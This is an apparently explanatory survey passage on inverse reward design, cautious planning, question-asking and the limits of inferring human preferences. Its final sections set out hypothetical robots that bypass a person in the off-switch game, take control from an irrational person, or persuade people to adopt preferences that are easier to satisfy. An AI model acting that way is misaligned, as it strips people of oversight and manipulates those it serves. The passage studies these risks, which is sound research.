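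*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a model in which the proxy is independent of the environment once the true reward is fixed. This simplifies the mathematics, but a robot that interpreted its proxy this way could not take into account that the training map had no lava.

### How listeners infer more than a sentence literally means

People draw similar conclusions from ordinary speech. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that some are not, even though the sentence would still be true if all of them were red. They reason that a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. This inference, which linguists call *pragmatic* interpretation, depends on what the speaker could have said instead, just as the robot's conclusion about grass depends on the proxies the designer could have written.

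Formal models of pragmatics start with a literal listener, who uses only the dictionary meanings of words. A speaker chooses words that would work well for that listener, and a pragmatic listener infers what the speaker meant from those words. In IRD, the literal optimiser corresponds to the literal listener, the designer to the speaker, and the robot that uses IRD to the pragmatic listener. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot told "Do not go into the water". Standing still obeys the literal instruction, but a pragmatic robot would infer that the speaker wants something else, because anyone who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

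Some evidence suggests that people interpret designed objects in this way too. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to place identical-looking keys on trays in a simulated room, so that a stranger could guess which door each key opened. Another 50 people then guessed. In one layout, a key lay on a tray equally far from doors 1 and 2. People tended to pick door 2, because a helpful designer would have put a key for door 1 on one of the trays to the left.

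A model in which designers considered what users would infer matched the placements much better (correlation 0.95) than one in which they only minimised walking distance (0.32). The difference was smaller for the people who guessed (0.95 and 0.91). The designers already knew what the users wanted, and the users had to work out how the room functioned. The study therefore supports the general pattern of reasoning behind IRD, but does not test whether people write reward functions as IRD assumes.

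The designer in IRD is also less strategic than the speaker in some models of conversation. She writes her proxy as if the robot will follow it literally. Filan asked whether she would write something different if she knew the robot would interpret it. Hadfield-Menell agreed that she might, but said the model was meant for designers who have not thought that far ahead. He added that the model leaves out the evidence in people's choice of training environments, which they make partly to show what they think is important.

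Filan also worried that interpretation would make a system less predictable. He compared the text editor Emacs, which does exactly what he types, with Google, which tries to guess what he means. Hadfield-Menell replied that an AI system following its instructions literally in a complex setting is often "predictably bad".

A pragmatic listener can do worse than a literal one if it misjudges what the speaker had in mind. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated an expert advising a mushroom forager. The expert might be thinking only of the first patch or of later patches too. A forager that knew which used reasoning equivalent to IRD, and it chose better mushrooms in later patches than a forager that took the advice literally. But when the expert was thinking only of the first patch and the forager assumed the advice was meant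 more generally, the forager did worse than the literal one. Having the forager infer how far ahead the expert was thinking reduced this risk.

A robot that uses IRD could make the same mistake about its training environment. Suppose the designer never thought about lava and gave it a weight of 0, but the robot wrongly believes that she tested it on the map with the lava shortcut. The robot would conclude that she had watched it cross the lava and was satisfied. The probability it assigns to her true weight being −10 would then fall from 33% to about 4%.

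## Acting on an uncertain reward: averages, worst cases and questions

Inverse reward design gives the robot a list of possible true objectives and a probability for each. The designer must still choose a rule for turning that list into a plan, and the robot's behaviour depends heavily on that choice. For example, after training on a map without lava, the robot considers reward weights of −10, 0 and +10 for lava equally likely, and under some rules it will drive straight through the lava.

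Suppose two routes lead to the target, and each step still has a weight of −1. Route A takes 4 steps and crosses one lava square. Route B takes 8 steps and crosses none.

| True weight for lava | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | +6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximises average reward takes route A. A literal optimiser also takes route A, because the designer gave lava a weight of 0. IRD has made the first robot much less sure about lava's weight, but the robot still takes the same route because the average weight is also 0.

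Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined IRD with *worst-case planning*, in which the robot chooses the plan that scores highest under the least favourable reward function it still considers possible. A worst-case planner takes route B and stays out of the lava. If lava turns out to be worth +10, the planner has given up 14 points.

### A cautious robot may have no reason to ask

Now suppose the robot can ask the designer what lava is worth, and she answers correctly. It will take route B if the answer is −10 and route A otherwise, for an average of (−8 − 4 + 6)/3 = −2. The robot that plans for the average would have scored −4 without asking, so the answer is worth 2 points to it.

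The answer is worth nothing to the worst-case planner, because its worst result after asking is −8 and it can already guarantee −8 by taking route B. If asking subtracts even a hundredth of a point, the planner will take route B without asking.

There are rules between these two. One, which financial analysts call *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), averages only the worst part of the range. In this example, it could average the worst two of the three cases:

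| Planning rule | Route A | Route B | Ask first | Most it would give up to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal (lava is 0) | −4 | −8 | −4 | 0 |
| Average | −4 | −8 | −2 | 2 |
| Average of the worst two cases | −9 | −8 | −6 | 2 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 | −8 | 0 |

Russell argued that an uncertain machine will both ask questions and act cautiously, but a machine can do one without the other. The robot that plans for the average asks questions, but drives through the lava if nobody is there to answer. The worst-case planner avoids the lava and has no reason to ask anyone. The rule in the third row does both, but only because of the numbers in this example. If it averaged the worst third of cases, it would be a worst-case planner.

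A worst-case planner does have a reason to ask when none of its options is safe. Suppose route B crosses a square of mud, and the robot knows that either lava or mud has a weight of −10 and the other has a weight of 0. Route A's worst case is now −14 and route B's is −18. If the robot asks which terrain is bad, it can take the other route and score at least −8, so asking is worth up to 6 points. If the robot has a safe detour, which designers would usually want to provide, it loses this reason to ask and can go on avoiding lava forever without learning whether it needs to.

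One solution is to use separate rules for acting and for asking. The robot could take route B whenever it has no answer, but use averages to decide whether a question is worthwhile. Asking would then raise its average from −8 to −2, a gain of 6 points. This is three times the gain for the robot that plans for the average, because the cautious robot gives up more points on average when it has no answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their robot would avoid good surprises, such as a "giant pot of gold", as well as bad ones. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to dealing with faulty objectives, but did not build a robot that asked them.

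### The worst case of each step or of the whole route

The appendix to "Inverse Reward Design" compares two versions of worst-case planning. In both, the robot draws a sample of possible weights w₁, w₂, … from its posterior. It can then look for the trajectory with the best worst-case total:

maximise over ξ: min over wᵢ of wᵢ·φ(ξ)

Or it can take the worst case separately at every step and add up the results:

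maximise over ξ: Σₜ min over wᵢ of wᵢ·φ(sₜ)

The second version is more pessimistic because it can assume a different reward function at each step. Suppose a 4-step route crosses one square of lava and one of mud, and the robot again knows that exactly one of them has a weight of −10. The route scores −14 whichever one it is. The step-by-step version counts both as −10 and gives the route −24, a score it could never receive. A robot using this version would choose an 18-step detour on dirt, which scores −18 and is 4 points worse than the route's true score.

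Despite this, the step-by-step version was substantially more robust in a comparison that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran before their main experiment. They suggest this is because the robot has only a limited sample of weights. Suppose the weights for lava and mud are independent, each equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and the robot draws five samples. The whole-route version finds the worst case only if a single sample has −10 for both, which happens 45% of the time. In the step-by-step version, the two −10s can come from different samples, so it finds the worst case 75% of the time.

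The step-by-step version is also easier to compute, because taking the minimum at each state produces an ordinary reward function that a standard planner can optimise. But the robot then behaves as if it were certain of a pessimistic reward function, which also explains why it has no reason to ask.

### What the worst case is measured against

Adding the same amount to every plan's score never changes which plan has the best average, but it can change which has the best worst case if the amount differs between reward functions. Suppose the robot subtracts route A's score from each route's score under every lava weight. Route A then always scores 0, and route B scores +6, −4 or −14. Route A's average is still 4 points higher, but its worst case is now better than route B's, so the worst-case planner takes route A through the lava.

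The robot has only moved the zero point of its features, which is usually arbitrary, while the routes and the designer's wishes have stayed the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a worst-case planner needs a sensible reference point, and they compare three.

Staying at the start scores 0 under every reward function, so the robot tends not to move when it is very unsure. If reaching the target were worth 10 points and route B were closed, route A's worst case would be 10 − 14 = −4, and the robot would stay at the start.

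**Behaviour in training.** The robot compares each plan with what it would have done on the training map under the designer's proxy. In the earlier example, it took a 10-step dirt path, which scores −10 whatever lava is worth. Relative to that score, route A's worst case is −4 and route B's is +2, so the robot takes route B.

The robot can also compare each route with everything else it could do. For each set of weights, it subtracts log ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ from the route's score. The subtracted term is often close to the best score available under those weights. Here the best scores under the three sets of weights are −8, −4 and +6. Relative to them, route A scores about −6, 0 and 0, while route B scores about 0, −4 and −14. The robot takes route A because missing out on valuable lava now counts as the worst outcome.

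If the robot ruled out the +10, this last reference point would also lead it to route B. Its advantage is that it restores the robot's reason to ask. A robot that knows the answer can always take the best route, so asking raises its worst case from about −6 to 0. The drawback is that the robot's caution depends on how good it thinks an unknown terrain might be.

Behaviour in training was the best reference point in the preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the training and test maps were so similar that the robot could usually find a route like the ones it already knew. They expect the right reference point to depend on the situation.

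### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in *Lavaland*, a simulated grid on which a robot moves in four directions. The true objective was to reach the target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, and compared a robot that optimised the given reward literally with robots that used IRD and worst-case planning.

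In two of the four tests, the robot could identify every terrain, including lava. The first tested the side-effect problem, using a reward function written without lava in mind. The second tested a form of reward hacking, in which the robot had two sensors that agreed on every square in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A literal optimiser may drive to the lava if its reward relies on the wrong sensor. A robot that uses IRD is uncertain which sensor to rely on, so worst-case planning sends it to a square that both read as the target. The IRD robots did better than the literal optimiser in both tests.

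The other two tests were harder because the robot had no label for lava. It saw each square as 50 numbers, whose typical values depended on the terrain. The designer wanted +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had forgotten that lava might exist. In one test, she turned these values into a reward by fitting a linear formula to 1,000 examples of the three terrains she knew about. The results were much like those of the first two tests. Many formulas would have fitted the training map equally well, and because some of them gave lava a very low score, a worst-case planner avoided it.

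In the last test, the designer trained a classifier to sort squares into dirt, grass and target, and attached her rewards to those categories. Every method did considerably worse. The classifier had to put each lava square into one of the three categories, and there was a good chance that it would label at least one lava square a target. The IRD robots also had a harder inference to make, because the classifier had discarded some of the information before they worked out which rewards fitted the training behaviour and how uncertain to be. This is the least encouraging of the four results, since designers often build rewards on a classifier's output.

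The measure favours caution, because a robot that never moved would never touch lava. No real designer took part in the tests. The proxy rewards were random in the first two tests, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose them in the other two. The robots considered only rewards that were linear in their features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if a robot saw each terrain as a mixture of red, green and blue, probably no linear reward would describe what the designer wanted, so IRD could not be expected to work well.

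### What caution gains and loses

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment with almost the same choice of routes. A simulated learner knew the reward of every square but one in a small grid. It saw a single demonstration, which was consistent with the unknown square being good or bad. When it planned for the average score, it cut through the unknown square, with an expected score of 8.0 against 5.2 for going round. When it subtracted two standard deviations from the average, the score for cutting through fell to 2.7, so the learner went round.

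That kind of rule can discourage asking even more than worst-case planning does. If a robot in the lava example scored every plan by its average minus two standard deviations, asking first would score −13.8 and route B would score −8. The robot would refuse a free answer because the rule counts the chance of a better-than-expected outcome as a risk. This is an example of Neth's point that some cautious agents decline free information.

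Bajgar and colleagues also compared the two attitudes on 100 random grids. The learner saw five short demonstrations, then planned either for the average or for the worst 10% of the reward functions in its posterior. They estimated the posterior with ValueWalk, which is accurate but slow; QVIRL, their own faster method; and AVRIL, an older fast method. The scores below measure performance on the true reward, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best possible.

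| Method | Planning for the average | Planning for the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL | −22.2 | 36.7 |

With a good posterior, caution made little difference. With AVRIL, it improved behaviour from worse than random to moderately useful. AVRIL was badly overconfident, as its 90% ranges contained the true reward only 52% of the time. Caution may therefore be most valuable as protection against a poor posterior. However, these grids contained nothing as rare and harmful as lava, so a cautious learner with a good posterior had few disasters to avoid.

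### Choosing what to ask

The researchers who extended IRD mostly gave the system a separate rule for choosing questions, so its motive to ask no longer depended on how it planned. In Active Inverse Reward Design, Mindermann and colleagues had the system pick the question whose answer it expected to be most informative about the true objective. This expected information is the uncertainty about what the designer will answer, minus the part that comes only from her own inconsistency:

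information = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true objective)]

H is *entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty, and E is the average over the system's current beliefs. Without the second term, the system would tend to choose questions that the designer answers almost at random.

The most informative question is not always the most useful one. In the lava example, "Is lava worth −10?" and "Is lava worth +10?" each provide 0.92 bits of information if the designer answers correctly. But for a robot that plans for the average, asking the first question raises expected reward by 2 points, while asking the second raises it by only about 0.67. A "no" to the second question still leaves the robot unsure whether lava is harmless or terrible.

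Mindermann and colleagues tried two kinds of question. The designer either picked the best of a few reward functions, or set the weights for one to three features while the system held the others fixed. They simulated a choice among 100 flights, each with 20 features, and a 10 × 10 grid with hot objects to approach and cold ones to avoid. After each of 20 questions, they measured the system's *regret* in 100 new environments. Regret is the reward a system loses by not behaving in the best possible way.

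After as few as five small questions, the system outperformed ordinary IRD, even when it picked the questions at random. It did substantially better still when it chose questions for the information they would provide. Large questions, which offered many reward functions at once, were more informative at first but less informative later, because the answers mostly showed what was best in training and little about the alternatives.

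In another test, the true reward contained hundreds of interactions between features. The system could learn this reward by asking only about simple linear rewards, if its prior allowed for interactions. A system that wrongly assumed the reward was linear became confident but performed badly, much as a robot does when its prior leaves out a feature.

The answers all came from a simulated designer, and the system was given that designer's error rate. Mindermann and colleagues had gone back to planning for the average, so their system had no protection once it could ask no more questions. They acknowledge that it cannot learn the weight of a feature that never appears in training, so it would have no more information about lava than the original robot had.

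### Tests with people who write rewards

Ratner and colleagues compared their method, in which people design a separate reward for each training environment, with the usual practice of designing one reward for all the environments. They recruited 30 people online to design rewards for a grid world and 60 to design them for a simulated robot arm, which had to move around a person and a vase. Each participant used both methods, adjusting sliders until the robot followed a route shown on the screen.

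Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also found it much easier. In the grid world, their average rating for ease and speed rose from 2.35 to 5.49.

Ratner and colleagues also tested the basic idea of IRD on rewards that real people had written. They took the single reward each person had written for all the environments and treated it as evidence about the true reward instead of following it literally. This reduced regret in the grid world, though separate rewards for each environment still did better.

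In further grid world studies, dividing the work helped most clearly when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With two, the task was easy either way, and with all five, the designer had to consider every feature at once in both conditions. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Participants also had a correct route to copy, whereas a real designer has to decide what the robot should do. The robot again planned for the average, so the study did not test caution.

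Someone still has to choose the environments, and in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) the system suggests them. The designer writes a reward, the system infers what she might want, and it then proposes the environment in which her next reward would give it the most information. She revises the reward and the process repeats.

They tested this on a simplified driving simulator in which a car had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, the method reduced regret faster than choosing environments at random or picking the most crowded ones. Crowded roads tended to repeat difficulties that earlier revisions had already solved. One of the environments the system suggested was a fairly empty road with two other cars, on which the current reward made the car crash.

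Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then used the method over four rounds of design. The resulting rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than those from the other two ways of choosing environments. In some of the most useful environments the method suggested, the car broke none of the seven rules that He and Dragan used to count violations. In several of these, it narrowly missed another car. A designer would want to correct that, but a simple collision test would not detect it.

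The system can only suggest environments that its simulator can produce, so it will never suggest a map with lava if the simulator has no lava. He and Dragan note that if the real world is drastically different from the simulated one, the robot can still fail in ways nobody anticipated.

### Recent work and real robots

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had the robot ask for demonstrations instead of asking about rewards. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and ignore how close it passes to a laptop. The robot cannot tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too focused on the cup to show that she does. With their method, the robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, names one in plain language ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for more demonstrations.

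In simulation, this generally recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features. Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It became slightly worse when the robot just asked for more demonstrations (−0.018) or first showed what it had learned (−0.016).

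The gain is small, and much of it came from how the robot used the new demonstrations. After naming a feature, the robot could assume that people had concentrated on it and give it more weight. Without this weighting, the new demonstrations made the reward worse (−0.017), and with the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature did not reduce people's workload, and only five of the twelve preferred it. Merker and colleagues made sure that the robot always named the right feature, so the study with people did not test whether it could find the gap itself. Because a terrain that never appeared in any demonstration would not vary at all, the method could mistake it for one that people had handled carefully.

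Other researchers have the robot guess what a person would want. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) used a language model to infer the purpose behind a demonstration, such as packing art supplies, and to decide which new objects serve that purpose. A robot that had learned to pack a paintbrush could then pack modelling clay but leave a toothbrush. In simulated tests with more than 50 new objects, the method predicted which of two behaviours a person would prefer more accurately than methods based on appearance or similar names. It also chose suitable objects on a real robot arm in two of the tasks.

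A language model would presumably recognise lava as dangerous, so this approach could fill some of the gaps that made the IRD robot cautious, but it would lack that robot's caution. Amin and colleagues say that their system does not yet measure how confident it should be or hold back when it is unsure, and they propose having it ask the user questions.

Language models can also write the reward function. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, had GPT-5 write reward code for 16 simulated robot tasks, watch the robots' behaviour and revise the code over five rounds. An earlier system that saw only numerical scores had produced a reward that made a humanoid robot throw a package it was supposed to push. GPT-5 corrected this by watching the robot's behaviour. The robot literally follows the single reward function that results, so the process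 can correct only faults that appear in the simulated tasks. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) is closer to worst-case planning, since it trains a system against a set of plausible rewards, limited to those sufficiently correlated with the true one.

The tests on physical robots have therefore been small and have covered asking and guessing more than cautious planning. Bajgar and colleagues point out that inverse reinforcement learning already works at large scale in Google Maps and has driven cars in heavy traffic, but that such systems generally learn a single best estimate of the reward. Their method keeps a full posterior and can learn from raw images, as they have shown in two Atari games.

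## Whether a true objective exists and can be inferred

Cautious planning and well-chosen questions both depend on the robot's posterior, which is only as good as its assumptions about the person who supplied the evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that inverse reward design (IRD) requires a prior that includes something close to the true objective, features that can express that objective, and a designer whose mistakes are random and independent of one another. They left the case of consistently biased designers to later work.

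Consistent biases make it hard to infer what a person wants. Some critics go further and doubt that she has a single objective to infer.

### A designer whose mistakes all point the same way

On the earlier training map, the dirt path is longer than the shortcut across the grass. The designer's true weight for grass is again equally likely to be 0 or −2. With β at 0.5, a designer whose true weight is −2 has an 88% chance of writing a proxy that leads to the path.

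Now suppose she minds grass, but her screen shows only how many steps the robot took, so she judges each test by that alone. She will write a proxy that leads across the grass 88% of the time. A robot that assumes her mistakes are random will draw the wrong conclusion, and more maps of the same kind will make it more confident:

| Proxies that lead across the grass | Probability that she minds grass (β = 0.5) | Same, for a robot that expects more mistakes (β = 0.1) |
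|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 40.1% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 31.0% |
| 5 | 0.005% | 11.9% |

Random mistakes would largely cancel out. If four of her five proxies led to the path and one led across the grass, the first robot would assign a 99.8% probability to her minding grass. Biased mistakes accumulate, and a robot that assumes a higher error rate still reaches the wrong answer, only more slowly.

The robot could allow for the bias by starting with a probability of 0.5 that she judges by steps alone. After five proxies that lead across the grass, it would estimate the chance that she minds grass at about one in three. Further maps would not change this estimate, because a designer who minds grass but cannot see the damage writes the same proxies as one who does not mind.

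### Telling preferences from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the same difficulty affects any attempt to learn preferences from behaviour alone. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). The paper even assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her would teach the observer nothing more.

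Every reward function fits this evidence. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π.

Russell gives the example of a chess player who loses because of a bad move. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational might conclude that she wanted to lose. Several other accounts fit her play just as well:

| Assumed way of choosing moves | Inferred aim |
|---|---|
| Looks a few moves ahead and picks the best move she can see | To win |
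| Always does exactly what serves her aim | To play the very moves she plays |
| Looks a few moves ahead and picks what seems the worst move for her aim | To lose |
| Follows fixed rules, whatever her aim | None |

All four accounts predict every move she will make. Asking her does not distinguish between them, because her answer is also behaviour, and each account can be extended to predict that she will say she wanted to win.

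When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce an explanation, and argue that this does not help:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can compute the person's behaviour from them. The pair therefore cannot be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
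2. A few extra lines of code turn a description of her behaviour into the account with fixed rules and no aim. The same is true of the perfect player, whose reward function gives 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. Both accounts are therefore about as simple as any account can be.
3. The sensible account, in which she tries to win and makes mistakes, also has to describe her biases in detail. It is probably more complex, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.
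4. Reversing both the aim and the way of choosing moves turns the sensible account into the one where she wants to lose. This adds only two minus signs, so the two accounts are about equally simple.

The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers had this effect, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree, and sometimes change their minds, about what counts as rational.

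Even if the third step is wrong, the fourth implies that the observer cannot tell whether she wants to win or to lose. The reversed sign in Carey's game was a programmer's mistake, but here no amount of observation can rule out a reversed sign. The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible account had the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the argument to languages in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short.

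Looking at how a person reaches a decision might help to infer what they want. In one example, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. Only one pair of cards would beat her, but Bob has been playing confidently. She may want the money and call because the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and call because his confidence suggests he has the better hand. If an observer could see that her reasoning used only the cards, she would be much more likely to want the money. But the observer would have to know which parts of her reasoning represented the cards and which represented Bob.

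People judge each other's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small number of them, together with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

### Small errors in the model of behaviour

A machine may have such assumptions slightly wrong, but some errors are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analysed the common assumption that people choose better actions more often, with some random noise. If the machine is wrong only about the amount of noise, and has unlimited data, the reward function it infers still ranks all policies correctly.

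Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that two other errors can do much more damage. One concerns the *discount rate*, which sets how much less a later reward counts. The following numbers illustrate their argument. A woman can walk to a shop directly, which is worth 1 to her, or through a park, which is worth 0 for the first half of the walk and 2 for the second. At her discount rate of 0.90, a reward one step later counts for 90% as much, so the park route is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and she prefers it.

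A machine that assumes a rate of 0.91 can explain her choices equally well by assigning a reward of −89.2 to the first half of the park route and +100 to the second half, because −89.2 + 0.91 × 100 = 1.8. If somebody later corrects the rate to 0.90 but keeps the inferred rewards, the value of the park route falls to 0.8, and the machine will send her straight to the shop.

Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen even if the error in the discount rate is arbitrarily small, in any environment where actions make a difference. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Even a tiny error can lead to a distance of about 0.5, which is typical of two unrelated reward functions.

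The other error concerns how actions affect the world. Suppose a machine watches someone move on an icy grid, where a person who aims right is equally likely to land on the square directly to the right or on either square diagonally to the right. One possible reward function gives +1 for each of the three squares. Another gives −1 for the square directly to the right and +2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If the squares to the left have the opposite rewards, both functions explain everything the person does on the ice. On dry ground, where people always land where they aim, the first function favours going right and the second favours going left.

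These are worst-case results, so a single contrived reward function is enough to defeat a guarantee. Rewards of −89.2 followed by +100 would be an odd description of how someone feels about a walk in the park. Skalse and Abate suggest that a machine might avoid the problem by considering a narrower set of reward functions, but the set would have to include the true one.

### How much psychology is enough

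Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, they identify conditions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. A more accurate model would then reliably lead to better inferences. They also tested their conclusions on control tasks, using simulated and human data.

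Skalse and Abate object that this result measures error by the numerical difference between two reward functions. Rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 for tea are numerically close, but one describes someone who likes tea and the other someone who dislikes it. They add that the result assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and relies on a technical condition that may not hold in typical cases.

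Experiments suggest that a roughly correct model can be good enough. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared machines given an accurate model of a person's irrationality with machines that assumed only random noise. The machines that assumed noise did far worse, for example when the person planned short-sightedly in a driving task. But in many cases, a machine with the right type of irrationality and the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noise. Skalse and Abate ask what could go wrong for some reward function, while these experiments measured what happened for the ones tested, so the results do not conflict. Both are relevant to a designer who worries about rare disasters.

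Better psychology can also help a machine find better evidence. Suppose the robot that assigns a one in three probability to the designer minding damage to the grass shows her a photograph of the damage before she writes her next proxy. If the photograph corrects her bias and her new proxy leads to the path, the probability rises to 79%. A second such proxy raises it to 96%. But the robot has to assume that her choices reflect her wishes better with the photograph than without it, because her behaviour alone would fit equally well with the photograph having distracted her from what she wanted. The assumption is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and most people would readily accept it.

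Russell agrees that machines will have to model how people actually think. People do not compare every possible course of action. Someone writing an essay chooses among tasks such as writing the introduction, rather than among all possible sequences of words. A machine that does not know which task the writer is working on will probably misinterpret the writer's actions.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead learns the link between preferences and behaviour from data. Someone still has to supply examples in which the true reward is known, so the examples now contain the normative assumptions.

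### Unsure which objective, or unsure whether there is one

All these methods assume that a true objective exists. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that there may not be one. Assistance games assume that a person has a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number on a single scale. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If he was right, no utility function can represent everything a person values. In that case, Spizzirri writes, "there is no right weighting to know", so better data would not help.

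Doubt about which utility function a person has is different from doubt about whether she has one. Suppose a robot can do one of three things with a woman's garden:

| Plan | Quiet | Fun for her children |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the garden | 10 | 2 |
| Build a playground | 3 | 8 |
| Pave it over | 2 | 1 |

A robot might believe that she cares about only one of these columns and that each is equally likely. The garden then averages 6 and the playground 5.5, so the robot keeps the garden if it cannot ask her. If it can ask, her answer will determine which it chooses. But she may care about both columns and have no rate at which she would exchange one for the other. In that case, the garden and the playground are *incomparable*, although both are better than paving.

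A small improvement can help distinguish the two cases. If a better design adds 1 to both of the playground's scores, the average rises to 6.5 and the first robot changes its plan. A woman who finds the options incomparable is no closer to a decision, because the playground is still much noisier and much more fun.

The usual technical reply is to keep several utility functions and rule out only the plans that do worse than another plan on all of them. Spizzirri considers this an improvement, but points out that the system still has to choose among the remaining plans. It can use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time, though Spizzirri thinks asking every time is impractical on a large scale. Asking fits well with Russell's proposal. Whether a machine would have to ask too often depends on how many important decisions involve incomparable values, which the philosophical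 argument cannot establish.

Spizzirri mainly criticizes specifications that no longer change, and accepts that fixed ones are often adequate for narrow tools that people monitor. Russell also wants machines to keep learning, but he and Spizzirri differ about what a machine should learn, since updating probabilities over a fixed list of utility functions always relies on the assumption that one of them is right.

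### What happens when people have to choose

A machine that assumes a person has one utility function can mistake a conflict between her values for carelessness. Benavoli and colleagues consider a rational person with two utility functions who has to state a preference between incomparable options. In their model, she combines the functions using a weight that varies a little each time, so she sometimes reverses her choice.

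Suppose the weight she puts on quiet is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and the rest goes to her children's fun. She will choose the garden whenever the weight on quiet is above about 0.46, which is about 60% of the time. She will never choose paving over the garden. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will infer that she makes many mistakes about playgrounds and none about paving.

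In the off-switch game, a robot that is sure of someone's preferences bypasses her instead of deferring to her if it thinks she makes mistakes. It would therefore bypass this woman on the decisions where her values conflict most, even though she has made no mistakes.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say that they cannot compare two options. They prove that if a rational person can say this, no alternative is clearly better for the robot than deferring to her, whether or not the robot is unsure of her preferences. This is weaker than proving that deferring is best, because the robot cannot rank incomparable options. If she also makes real mistakes, a robot that is certain of her preferences again does better without her, and whether an uncertain robot does depends on the case. They expect a robot that must learn several utility functions to be more uncertain, and so to defer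 more often.

### Preferences that the machine can change

In the basic assistance game, the human's objective is fixed from the start. Real preferences change with experience, and a machine can influence how. Suppose a robot can either look after a woman's flowers or persuade her to like gravel, which is easier to maintain:

| Preferences that count | Look after the flowers | Persuade her to like gravel |
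|---|---|---|
| Her present ones | 6 | 2 |
| Her later ones | 6 | 9 |
| The average of both | 6 | 5.5 |

The robot's decision depends on which row its designer chooses, and that choice cannot be inferred from her behaviour. Russell asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average over time. He leaves open both this question and how to prevent a machine from gradually changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He compares such changes to the way culture and propaganda lead people to accept existing power structures.

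Counting only present preferences would stop the robot from promoting gravel, but it would be a poor general rule. Russell points out that newborn babies lack the rich preferences of adults, so change is essential to having human preferences. He thinks people acquire their preferences partly through a process like inverse reinforcement learning, by adopting ones that explain what others around them do.

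Uncertainty about which preferences count can make the problem worse. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine may change someone's preferences even if it assigns a very low probability to the new ones being her true ones. If the robot could make the woman so fond of gravel that it was worth 1,000 to her, a 1% probability that her later preferences count would be enough to make persuading her the better option. The expected value of persuading her would be 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 2 = 11.98, compared with 6 for looking after the flowers.

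Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine overrides a person's preferences when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves those preferences badly. But this definition has no natural baseline, so a machine that fails to make her perfectly rational also counts as overriding them. Milli and colleagues had argued that a robot should sometimes disobey people who make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe "the darker side of that argument", which is that the robot that best serves an irrational person might take control away from her.

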